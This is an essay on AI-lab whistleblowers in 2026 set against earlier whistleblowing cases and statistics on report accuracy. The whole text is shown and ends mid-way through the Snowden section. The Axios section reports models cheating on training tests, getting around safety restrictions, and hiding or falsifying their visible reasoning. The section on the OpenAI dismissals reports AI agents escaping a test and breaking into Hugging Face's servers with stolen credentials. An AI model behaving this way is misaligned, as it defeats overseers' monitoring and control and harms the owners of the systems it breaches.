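Jones, Balaji and the other named insiders made claims that outsiders could at least partly check against a product, a document or another witness. The AI insiders who drew the most attention in 2026 mostly offered less to check. Some resigned with a public warning, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. Three lost their jobs at OpenAI, and they and the company disagree about why.

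### Public resignations

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. The Next Web quotes Leike's parting statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements the same month, so others who left around then may have kept similar views to themselves to protect their shares.

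Leike knew how the company treated safety work because he had led some of it. He also had a stake in the question, since managers who lose an argument over resources often conclude that the company has its priorities wrong. Outsiders could have tested his complaint against the 20% promise only if an insider had told them how much computing power the team received. Disclosing that figure would have made his warning far more useful, but it might have breached his confidentiality agreement.

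OpenAI has since closed two more safety teams, according to The Next Web. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had argued in 2024 that safety staff must keep their colleagues' confidences. Anyone can verify the closures, and they fit Leike's complaint, but they do not prove neglect, because a company may close a safety team so that its members can work beside the engineers who build the models.

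A resignation also changes the group that stays behind. Suppose nine people know about a danger and five of them think the public should hear of it. If two of the five resign in protest without saying what they know, the remaining seven would vote four to three against disclosure. An insider who then asks around will find more support for management than before they left.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI announced that they were leaving within about a week in February 2026. One explained their decision in the *New York Times*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes that warned "the world is in peril". 10News reported that he also found it difficult to make sure the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. These statements do not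 show which particular decision at Anthropic, if any, had troubled him.

Tech Brew saw ethical concern as the common thread but acknowledged that the exact reasons varied. Large companies lose people all the time, so four exits in a week are not necessarily a revolt. If the three labs employed 8,000 people between them and 10% left each year, about 15 would leave in an ordinary week. Four senior departures in a week are more unusual, though the four people could still have had different reasons.

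Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). The posts had reached 100 million people two days later, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Paddo put the figure at 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

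Coxon said that "neither company is acting responsibly", which sounds like an allegation of misconduct, but he also said he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners at the time. His complaint was about the race itself, in which a lab can keep all its promises and still build something it cannot control. He published no documents and did not need any, because the labs say openly that they are trying to build such systems. Both paddo and CBS News have nevertheless called him a whistleblower, and by 9 October he had repeated his warning in testimony.

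Several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%. Others called the posts "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which the company would keep building AI. Paddo concludes that Coxon and Anthropic had never disagreed about the facts.

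That conclusion is mostly right, but Coxon's colleagues could confirm only that people at Anthropic thought the danger was serious, not that it was. People who chose to work at a company founded over worries about OpenAI may share the same mistakes. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes him a slightly better witness on this point than a safety researcher, since labs do not hire pretraining staff for their fear of AI. But that work gave him no special expertise in how often a powerful model escapes control.

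The unilateralist's curse is a weak objection to a resignation like his, even though many people could have written the same posts and he may have been wrong to think they would help. He gave nobody a method they could misuse, and Amodei and anyone else who disagreed could answer him the same day. The main risk was that the posts would cause more public alarm than the danger justified, which would do real harm if his forecast proved badly mistaken.

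### Two dozen unnamed sources

By contrast, the people who talked to Axios for its story of 24 November 2026 described what was happening inside the labs anonymously. Some of Mills's sources worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and others were outsiders who knew of the internal debates.

Many employees doubted that the strongest internal models could be safe to release, but they disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several lab employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

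Mills gives two technical reasons for the alarm. First, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and as models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Second, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

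Neither company's published reply denied any of this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining for one recent model to improve security. The replies don't establish how badly the models had behaved in tests. Some of the story already had support on the record. As Koch points out, OpenAI had reported in its paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

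Two dozen sources guard against factual errors much better than one, mainly if they learned the facts separately. If each source has a 10% chance of misunderstanding what happened in a test, three who learned about it separately will all be wrong only one time in 1,000. If all three heard about it in the same meeting, they may all repeat the same error, so the extra sources add very little. Sutskever's memo about Altman had a similar weakness.

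Requiring several sources also gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because it works as a partial vote. With the 25 fearless insiders from the earlier example, the chance that a harmful disclosure gets out falls from 98.7% to 36% if an editor refuses to publish until five of them have come forward. A good disclosure still gets through almost every time. But if insiders are afraid, and only 2% of those who favour a disclosure dare to make it, five of the 25 will almost never come forward, however good the disclosure is.

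The protection also shrinks as the company grows. Suppose 1,000 people know about a problem. If disclosure would be harmful, about 159 of them will wrongly favour it, and if 15% of those are willing to talk, a reporter can find 24 sources. If disclosure would be good, about 841 will favour it, and 25 will talk even if only 3% dare. The reporter finds about two dozen sources either way. To judge from that number whether the sources were right to speak, readers would have to know how many people had the same information and how safely they could talk, and the phrase "many employees" conveys neither.

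These doubts matter less for the Axios story than for some other leaks, partly because its main claim was about what employees believe. Two dozen people saying that staff are frightened is direct evidence that some of them are, but weaker evidence that nobody can control the models, which the sources disagreed about. The story also described problems in general terms and gave no technique that a rival or hacker could use, so an error in it would mainly have harmed the companies' reputations.

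Anonymous sources who described confidential tests were leaking, and many were also whistleblowing. Readers cannot ask them which model they meant, what it did, or whether they saw it themselves.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) describes their jobs in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the site's servers with stolen credentials. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme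 manager.

Balesni also worked with other companies on a commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor how AI models reason. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), all three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

OpenAI said at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in violation of its policies. On 9 October it added that it had established this through a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or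 speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what information the three were accused of mishandling.

The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) identifies those two as the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They denied any foul play in their communication with METR, and denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal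 to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that the dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Each of them also described what the company had told them privately. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given, though not in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." According to Koch, Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

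Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an unnamed executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but it had not. Both in the article Koch co-authored and on X, she said she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

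Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never shared confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company.

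Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Employers have fair reason to worry about them, because they erase records that could reveal a leak, but many people use them out of caution, as Sutskever did when he sent his memo to the directors.

OpenAI has not shown that the three researchers gave METR, Greenblatt or anyone else something they were not allowed to share, and the researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. Both sides could be describing the same events honestly. Korbak may have understood his role as METR's contact to cover answers that his managers thought it did not cover, as in the invented case of the two missing test runs. Here too, much depends on the lab's agreement with the evaluator. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but OpenAI publicly accused three named people and holds most of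 the evidence.

The timing looked bad for OpenAI. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, note that Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September. Two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord whose four commitments included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Within days, OpenAI dismissed METR's contact. An internal investigation would probably have begun before the accord, but whatever the company's reasons were, the dismissal undermined confidence in its promise.

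Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October about "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. The researchers' defence does not fit the label "whistleblower" well. If they did only what their jobs required, they were closer to internal auditors, whom Near and Miceli would count as whistleblowers only if they had reported wrongdoing.

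Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers' letter also said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. At about the time of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch afterwards, but the replay suggests that the two employees had identified a serious gap. They raised it internally, which carries the least risk of a harmful mistake, but the company did not act on the warning in time.

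### The July letter

The largest public statement by AI staff in 2026 did not require anyone to resign or leak anything. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,224, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

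The letter's signatories warned that if AI began to automate AI research, capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Governments and companies might then need the option to buy time. But competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked for a way to coordinate a slowdown.

The letter had 1,224 signatories, so no single person's misjudgment could have decided the outcome. Readers could also see the signatories' names, but not those of Axios' sources. Because the employers supported the request, signing was much safer than giving METR an answer that a manager might dislike.

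When Coxon resigned six weeks later, he could already see from the letter that more than a thousand people in the industry feared losing control of the technology, as he did. But the letter did not show whether he should quit and call his employers irresponsible. Many of the signatories presumably thought they could do more about the danger by staying.

To reach this agreement, the signatories kept their statement general. They asked for a policy and gave no evidence about any particular lab, and the companies that endorsed the letter did not have to admit to any failure. An investigator could not have learned from the letter why nobody had stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To find that out, METR needed logs and someone like Korbak to explain them.

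## How often whistleblowers turn out to be right

Outsiders have investigated too few disclosures at AI labs to show how often insiders there are right. Companies and governments elsewhere have tracked for years how often reports prove true, and their records give a first idea of how seriously to take the unilateralist's curse. The more often reports prove false, the more it matters that one person can make them alone, and the more reason an insider has to defer to colleagues who said nothing.

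### Company hotlines

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline and case-management software. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median substantiation rate was 44%, down from 46% the year before.

NAVEX calculates the rate by dividing the allegations that an organisation confirmed, wholly or partly, by all those it either confirmed or rejected. Allegations closed for lack of information do not count. Suppose a company receives 100 allegations, confirms 35, rejects 45 and closes 20 for lack of information. Its rate is 44%, although it confirmed only 35% of the allegations. NAVEX then takes the median across organisations, so a firm with ten reports counts as much as one with ten thousand.

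A tenth of organisations have substantiation rates of 8% or less, and another tenth have rates of 83% or more. Staff at one firm are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as staff at another, so much of the difference must come from what they report and how the employer investigates it. The employer is also judging itself. Allegations of retaliation have the lowest rate of the 24 types that NAVEX tracks, at 16%. Some of those employees probably mistook an ordinary bad review for revenge, but a manager's motive is also hard to prove, and the accused company has to find the proof.

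Reports from people who gave their names had a median substantiation rate of 50%, against 34% for anonymous reports. This matters for AI labs because AIWI's recent cases include far more anonymous insiders than named ones. People who report anonymously may be less careful, but they also tend to report different things. The table gives NAVEX's 2025 figures for eight types of report, this time pooling reports from all organisations.

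| Type of report | Made anonymously | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

People who report a data breach nearly always give their names, and they can point to the exposed file. Reports about bullying managers are often anonymous, and the case may depend on whether a witness will talk. Anonymous reporters are also harder to question. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reports had any follow-up from the person who made them, so investigators often could not ask for a missing date or document.

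A report can be true even if investigators reject it. Suppose 60 of 100 allegations are true, and investigators confirm 75% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 47. They will also confirm 47 if only 40 are true but they are easier to persuade, confirming 95% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. A confirmation rate in the mid-forties therefore doesn't show whether most allegations are true, though it would be hard to explain if nearly all or almost none were.

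### Complaints and tips to government

American government agencies publish many whistleblower statistics, but most describe what happened to the whistleblower, not whether the disclosure was accurate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, investigates complaints from employees who believe their employer punished them for reporting a problem. It handles these complaints under more than 20 federal laws, though about three quarters of its cases fall under the main workplace-safety law. As of May 2026, the latest data on OSHA's data page covered the year ending in September 2023.

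OSHA completed 3,649 cases that year. It found merit in 23 of them (0.6%) and dismissed 2,154. Another 868 ended in a settlement, employees withdrew 562, and in the remaining 42 the employee went to federal court before OSHA had decided the case. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, which raises the success rate from 0.6% to about one in four.

Neither figure measures how often the original disclosure was true. Suppose a warehouse worker reports a blocked fire exit, an inspector confirms it, and the company dismisses her two months later for lateness. If OSHA accepts that lateness was the reason, her retaliation complaint fails, although she was right about the exit. Another worker might report a gas leak that turns out to be a harmless smell, and be fired the same afternoon. His retaliation complaint could succeed, because the law protects workers who make honest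 and reasonable mistakes.

The SEC, the investor-protection agency, pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The ratio of recipients to tips, 0.2%, is almost useless as a measure of accuracy, partly because the awards are mostly for tips from earlier years. Accurate tips also don't qualify if the penalties are too small or investigators already had the information. The SEC refused awards to 275 people, in some cases because it had not used their information, which may still have been correct.

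The number of tips is just as misleading. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. They are hardly typical of employees with something to disclose, but any accuracy rate for all tips would depend heavily on them. Leaving them out would raise the share of tips that earn an award from 0.2% to 0.3%, but the other problems would remain.

Most disclosures to government also never receive a full investigation. The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from American federal employees and can refer them to the agency concerned for investigation. It opened 2,535 disclosure cases in fiscal 2025 and closed 2,609, according to FEDmanager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's analysis of the office's data, which found that it referred only 27 for investigation.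 The other 99% were not necessarily false. Some would have been trivial or outside the office's powers, and others were not examined closely enough to establish whether they were true.

The Australian state of New South Wales comes closer to counting accurate disclosures. Its current law on disclosures by public officials took effect in October 2023. In the first nine months, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Oversight of the Public Interest Disclosures Act 2022 Annual Report 2023–24*, public bodies received 1,330 voluntary disclosures, finalised 735, and found serious wrongdoing in 81, or 11% of those finalised.

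The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Australian officials are four times less reliable than the employees in NAVEX's data. A hotline report counts as substantiated if it is partly correct, whereas the New South Wales figure covers only serious wrongdoing. If an official reports a colleague for taking gifts worth $5,000 and the gifts turn out to be worth $50, a company might record the report as partly substantiated, but the report probably wouldn't be counted among the 81. The final New South Wales rate could well be higher, because the remaining 595 disclosures were still open after nine months and serious allegations often take longest to investigate.

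### Lawsuits on the government's behalf

The American False Claims Act provides a stricter test. It lets a private person sue a company for cheating the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The case starts in secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join the suit (called intervening) or leave the whistleblower to continue alone. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

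The department does not routinely publish how many suits it joins, but lawyers have obtained its case records through freedom-of-information requests. *What New Data On FCA Enforcement Tells Us* (Mayrell, Windom and Friedman, 2022) covers cases resolved between 2017 and September 2021. Of the suits on which the department made a decision, it joined 28% in the first year and 36% in the last, with a peak of 41% in between. Between 91% and 98% of the suits it joined ended with money for the government. In most years, only 9% to 14% of the suits it declined brought in money, though the figure reached 19% in one year.

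*Digging Into FCA Stats*, Mayrell's earlier analysis of the same kind of records, found that 39% of all whistleblower suits resolved in the first half of fiscal 2020 ended with the defendant paying something, up from 24% in fiscal 2010. The similarity to the hotline rate is probably a coincidence. Lawsuits are expensive to bring, and lawyers who work for a share of the recovery have good reason to refuse weak cases. But an accurate allegation of fraud can still fail because the whistleblower cannot prove that the company acted knowingly.

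The department itself causes part of the large gap between the two groups of suits. Government lawyers presumably pick stronger cases, but they also bring money, staff and the power to demand documents, which would improve the odds of a mediocre case. They can also decline a sound case because the sum is small or they have too few people. A payment does not prove a claim, since companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, and the department describes its claims as allegations unless it notes otherwise.

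Some declined cases end in very large judgments. The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* lists $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments from declined suits in fiscal 2025, against $3.05 billion from suits it joined. According to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, most of the $2.29 billion came from two judgments, $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, both on appeal at the time. Without them, the total is about $400 million. A court can therefore accept an allegation that government lawyers chose not to pursue, though the result may take years to become final.

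The people who file these suits are also changing. According to TAF Coalition, which campaigns for the use of the Act, the department believes that "data miners" who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud are driving the increase. These data miners have never worked for the companies they accuse, so as they file more suits, the success rate will become a weaker measure of how often insiders are right.

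### When an uncertain report is worth making

None of these programmes supports the assumption that whistleblowers are nearly always right. But a report doesn't have to be more likely true than false to be worth making. Suppose a true report brings a benefit b, a false one does harm c, and the chance that the report is true is p. The expected value of reporting is p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive when p is above the break-even chance, c/(b + c).

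An engineer might think there is a 40% chance that her lab skipped a required safety test. If she tells a regulator in confidence and is right, the lab has to run the test, a benefit of 10 in arbitrary units. If she is wrong, a few people spend a week finding the records, a harm of 2. If she instead accuses her manager publicly and is right, the benefit might be 12, because publicity puts more pressure on the lab. If she is wrong, the harm might be 20, because the accusation would damage an innocent person's reputation and make the public less willing to believe the next whistleblower.

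| What she does | Benefit if true | Cost if false | Break-even chance | Expected value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator in confidence | 10 | 2 | 17% | +2.8 |
| Accuses her manager in public | 12 | 20 | 63% | −7.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. A report with a 40% chance of being true is worth making if a false report would do less than two thirds as much harm as a true one would do good. Most confidential reports easily meet that condition, unlike many public accusations.

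The result of the first step can also help her decide whether to take the second. Suppose the regulator would confirm 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. If it confirms hers, the chance that she is right rises from 40% to 84%, which is high enough to justify a public accusation if the lab still refuses to run the test. If it rejects her report, the chance falls to 13%, and she should probably stop. An investigator who answers to the accused manager might confirm only 30% of true reports and 5% of false ones. If that investigator rejects her report, the chance falls only to 33%, so she would still have good reason to try the regulator.

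The benefit is only what this report adds, including any misconduct it deters elsewhere. If a colleague has already told the regulator the same thing, a second report may add little except corroboration. An office that ignores 99 disclosures in 100 reduces both the benefit of true reports and the harm from false ones, so the break-even chance hardly moves. But both become tiny, and the engineer's risk of losing her job, which the formula omits, may then outweigh them.

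By the same formula, a hotline can become more useful even as its substantiation rate falls. Suppose it receives 100 reports a year, of which 44 are true, and better training brings in 50 more, of which 12 are true. The rate drops from 44% to 37%, but the new reports have a 24% chance of being right, which is above the example's 17% threshold for a confidential report. With the example's values, the extra reports add 12 × 10 − 38 × 2 = 44 units of net benefit.

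An insider who starts from one of these rates should not automatically lower it for the unilateralist's curse. The whistleblowers behind the 44% figure also chose to speak when others who knew may have kept quiet, so the rate already includes mistakes of this kind. Her estimate should be lower if her case is unusual, for instance because dozens of colleagues saw the same evidence and could have spoken safely, and higher if she has a document that settles the question.

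A true allegation can still be harmful to disclose. For example, a researcher may be right about how a model could help someone make a toxin, and do great harm by publishing the details. The substantiation rate measures only whether reports are true, while the unilateralist's curse concerns every kind of misjudgment about whether to act. For most reports about conduct, truth and benefit go together fairly well.

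### Warnings about the future

Investigators in all these programmes mostly look at things that have already happened, and some disclosures from AI labs are of this kind. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose internal evaluation finds that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with safeguards that staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An investigator could compare the evaluation with the public statement in an afternoon. Such a report resembles the product-safety and data-privacy reports that employers confirm about 70% of the time, although a lab's employees may find it harder to recognise a misleading summary of a test than a leaked customer file.

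It is harder to settle whether the safeguards are too weak, but testers could try to break them. No investigator can yet confirm that a model two generations away will escape human control. Bullock and Arnold think a proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers would probably not cover "fears of highly speculative future harms". A company that received such a warning on its hotline would probably close the case for insufficient information, and NAVEX leaves those cases out of its substantiation rate. A lab could therefore report a substantiation rate of 50% for its hotline even if nobody had examined the warnings that worried its staff most.

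The 83% rate for imminent threats doesn't apply to predictions that a new technology will cause a catastrophe. NAVEX uses the imminent-threat category for things like assaults and threats of assault, which usually have a victim or a witness. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions of catastrophe from a new technology.

Forecasts also need a different standard. If ten insiders each warn of a separate danger that has a 10% chance of happening, and one of the ten happens, their warnings were as good as they could be. A hotline that judged them by what happened would record a substantiation rate of 10%. Other forecasts have the opposite problem, that events can't prove them wrong. William Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that artificial general intelligence might arrive within three years, which will still have been a correct statement if it doesn't.

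Warnings are easier to assess when they include a fact as well as a forecast. Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, which anyone with access could have checked that day. But the attack gave the *New York Times* a reason to report their warning, and nobody knows how many similar warnings came before tests that went smoothly.

The break-even formula still works for forecasts, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who believes a disclosure could prevent a catastrophe might set the benefit at 1,000 and the harm of a false alarm at 10. The break-even chance is then 1%, which would seem to justify going public over almost any fear. But the benefit should be scaled by the chance that the disclosure prevents the catastrophe. If that chance is one in 1,000, the benefit is 1, and the break-even chance rises to 91%. People who agree about the danger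 can therefore disagree about whether to speak if they disagree about whether anyone would act on the warning.

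## Earlier whistleblowers judged in hindsight

It is too early to judge most warnings from AI labs, but some older disclosures are documented in court rulings, official inquiries and memoirs. Six have enough documentation to compare: the Pentagon Papers, the Challenger launch, the NSA leaks, Theranos, Facebook and Twitter. The comparison covers whether the claims were true, whether the person had tried internal routes, whether they disclosed more than they needed to, and what followed. People who disclose something can choose the route and the amount, but they can only estimate whether they are right and what will follow.

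### The Pentagon Papers

In the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, ordered a secret history of how the United States had become stuck in Vietnam. About 36 analysts worked on it, as Prados (2011) recounts in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*. One of them was Daniel Ellsberg of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. The study was about 7,000 pages long and documented two decades of official deceit about the war. Ellsberg had come to think the war was unjust, and in October 1969 he began photocopying the study.

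Daniel Ellsberg spent more than a year looking for someone in Washington who would act on the Pentagon Papers. In *Pentagon Papers*, a chapter of his memoir, he recalls that Senator William Fulbright took nearly all of the study but would not release it, and asked, "Isn't it after all only history?" Senator George McGovern promised to read it into the Senate record, then called a week later to say he couldn't. According to LSU Law Center's *The Daniel Ellsberg Pentagon Papers Trial*, Ellsberg also urged Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study. Fulbright's aide suggested the *New York Times*, and Ellsberg took the study there in March 1971.

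Before that, his wife Patricia had asked him the question behind the principle of conformity: if the senators did not think publication was worth the risk, why was he sure that they were wrong? He replied that he couldn't be sure, but that "I'm the only one who's read these documents", so he had to rely on his own judgement. This was a good answer about the senators but a weaker one about the other analysts, who knew at least the parts they had written and had kept quiet. Still, they had compiled their papers separately, and Ellsberg thought a reader needed perhaps a thousand pages to see the pattern. They also risked prison, so their silence is little evidence of what they thought.

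Nobody had to take Ellsberg's word, because the documents he leaked were the government's own. The National Archives (2011) confirmed that he and Anthony Russo, the former colleague who helped him copy the study, withheld the part about peace negotiations, whose release could have exposed talks while the war was still going on.

The government's lawyer, Erwin Griswold, still warned the Supreme Court that publishing 11 items would cause "great and irreparable harm". The two justices whose votes decided the case for the newspapers also expected some harm. In 1989 Griswold wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from publication, as Prados (2011) reports in *The Pentagon Papers*. Sims (1993) examined Griswold's secret brief in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers* and found many of its concerns plainly inadequate, but a few with substance.

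The consequences of Ellsberg's leak owed a lot to luck. The Conversation's *How Richard Nixon's obsession with Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers* (2021) reports that 71% of Americans already thought the war a mistake in a poll a month before publication. The article, by a historian, suggests that the story might have faded if Nixon had ignored it. Instead, the White House set up a secret unit that burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the men who ran that burglary later planned the Watergate break-in. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case because of the government's misconduct. TIME's *Pentagon Papers* noted that the dismissal left open whether he had broken the law. Ellsberg could not have foreseen any of this in 1971, so Nixon's downfall is poor evidence that Ellsberg had judged the risks well.

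### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned a vice-president in a memo that rubber seals in the boosters, called O-rings, could fail in cold weather. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes his warning that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". On 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast before the launch, Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the shuttle Challenger from flying.

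*Telecon Meeting*, by Boisjoly, describes a conference call in which Thiokol's engineers advised NASA against launching with the seals below 53 °F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. They expected the seals to be at 27 to 29 °F the next morning. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which the general manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly stopped arguing because nobody would answer him. Four executives voted without the engineers, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

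Years later Boisjoly told a reporter, "We were talking to the right people", meaning those with the power to stop the launch (NPR's *30 Years After Explosion, Challenger Engineer Still Blames Himself* (2016)). He was only partly right. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' opposition and would very probably have called off the launch if they had. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager at NASA, testified that he had decided not to pass the concern up, although his deputy had recommended doing so. He was in the same position as any of the five managers who could each stop a warning on its way to the board. Some later historians think the commission oversimplified the story and dismissed too much of what NASA's own engineers said.

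The engineers could have gone around him without contacting a newspaper or a regulator, by telephoning the programme manager, who was two levels up in the same programme. None did, perhaps because they thought as Ben Powers did, a NASA engineer who shared their worry. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes Powers as saying, "You don't override your chain of command".

Hindsight makes the engineers' case look stronger than it did that evening. NASA repeatedly asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he had to say that he lacked the data. If the true chance of disaster was one in five, the shuttle would probably have flown safely, and the engineers would have seemed timid. As the rocket cleared the tower, Bob Ebeling, another engineer, whispered that they had dodged a bullet. The warning would have been just as justified if the shuttle had flown safely, because a delay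 of a few days would have been far less serious than a one-in-five risk to seven lives.

They disclosed nothing outside the programme until it was too late to help the crew. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the commission that the call had taken place, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly gave it his memos. An executive rebuked Boisjoly for airing the company's dirty laundry, and the company quietly kept him away from NASA, as he later wrote. Colleagues shunned him, and he went on medical leave with depression, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*.

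### Snowden and the NSA

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large number of secret documents. The first story revealed that a secret court had ordered the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Three months earlier James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection of these phone records, and Congress ended it in that form a few weeks later. In 2020 an appeals court in California also found it illegal and said it might have been unconstitutional.

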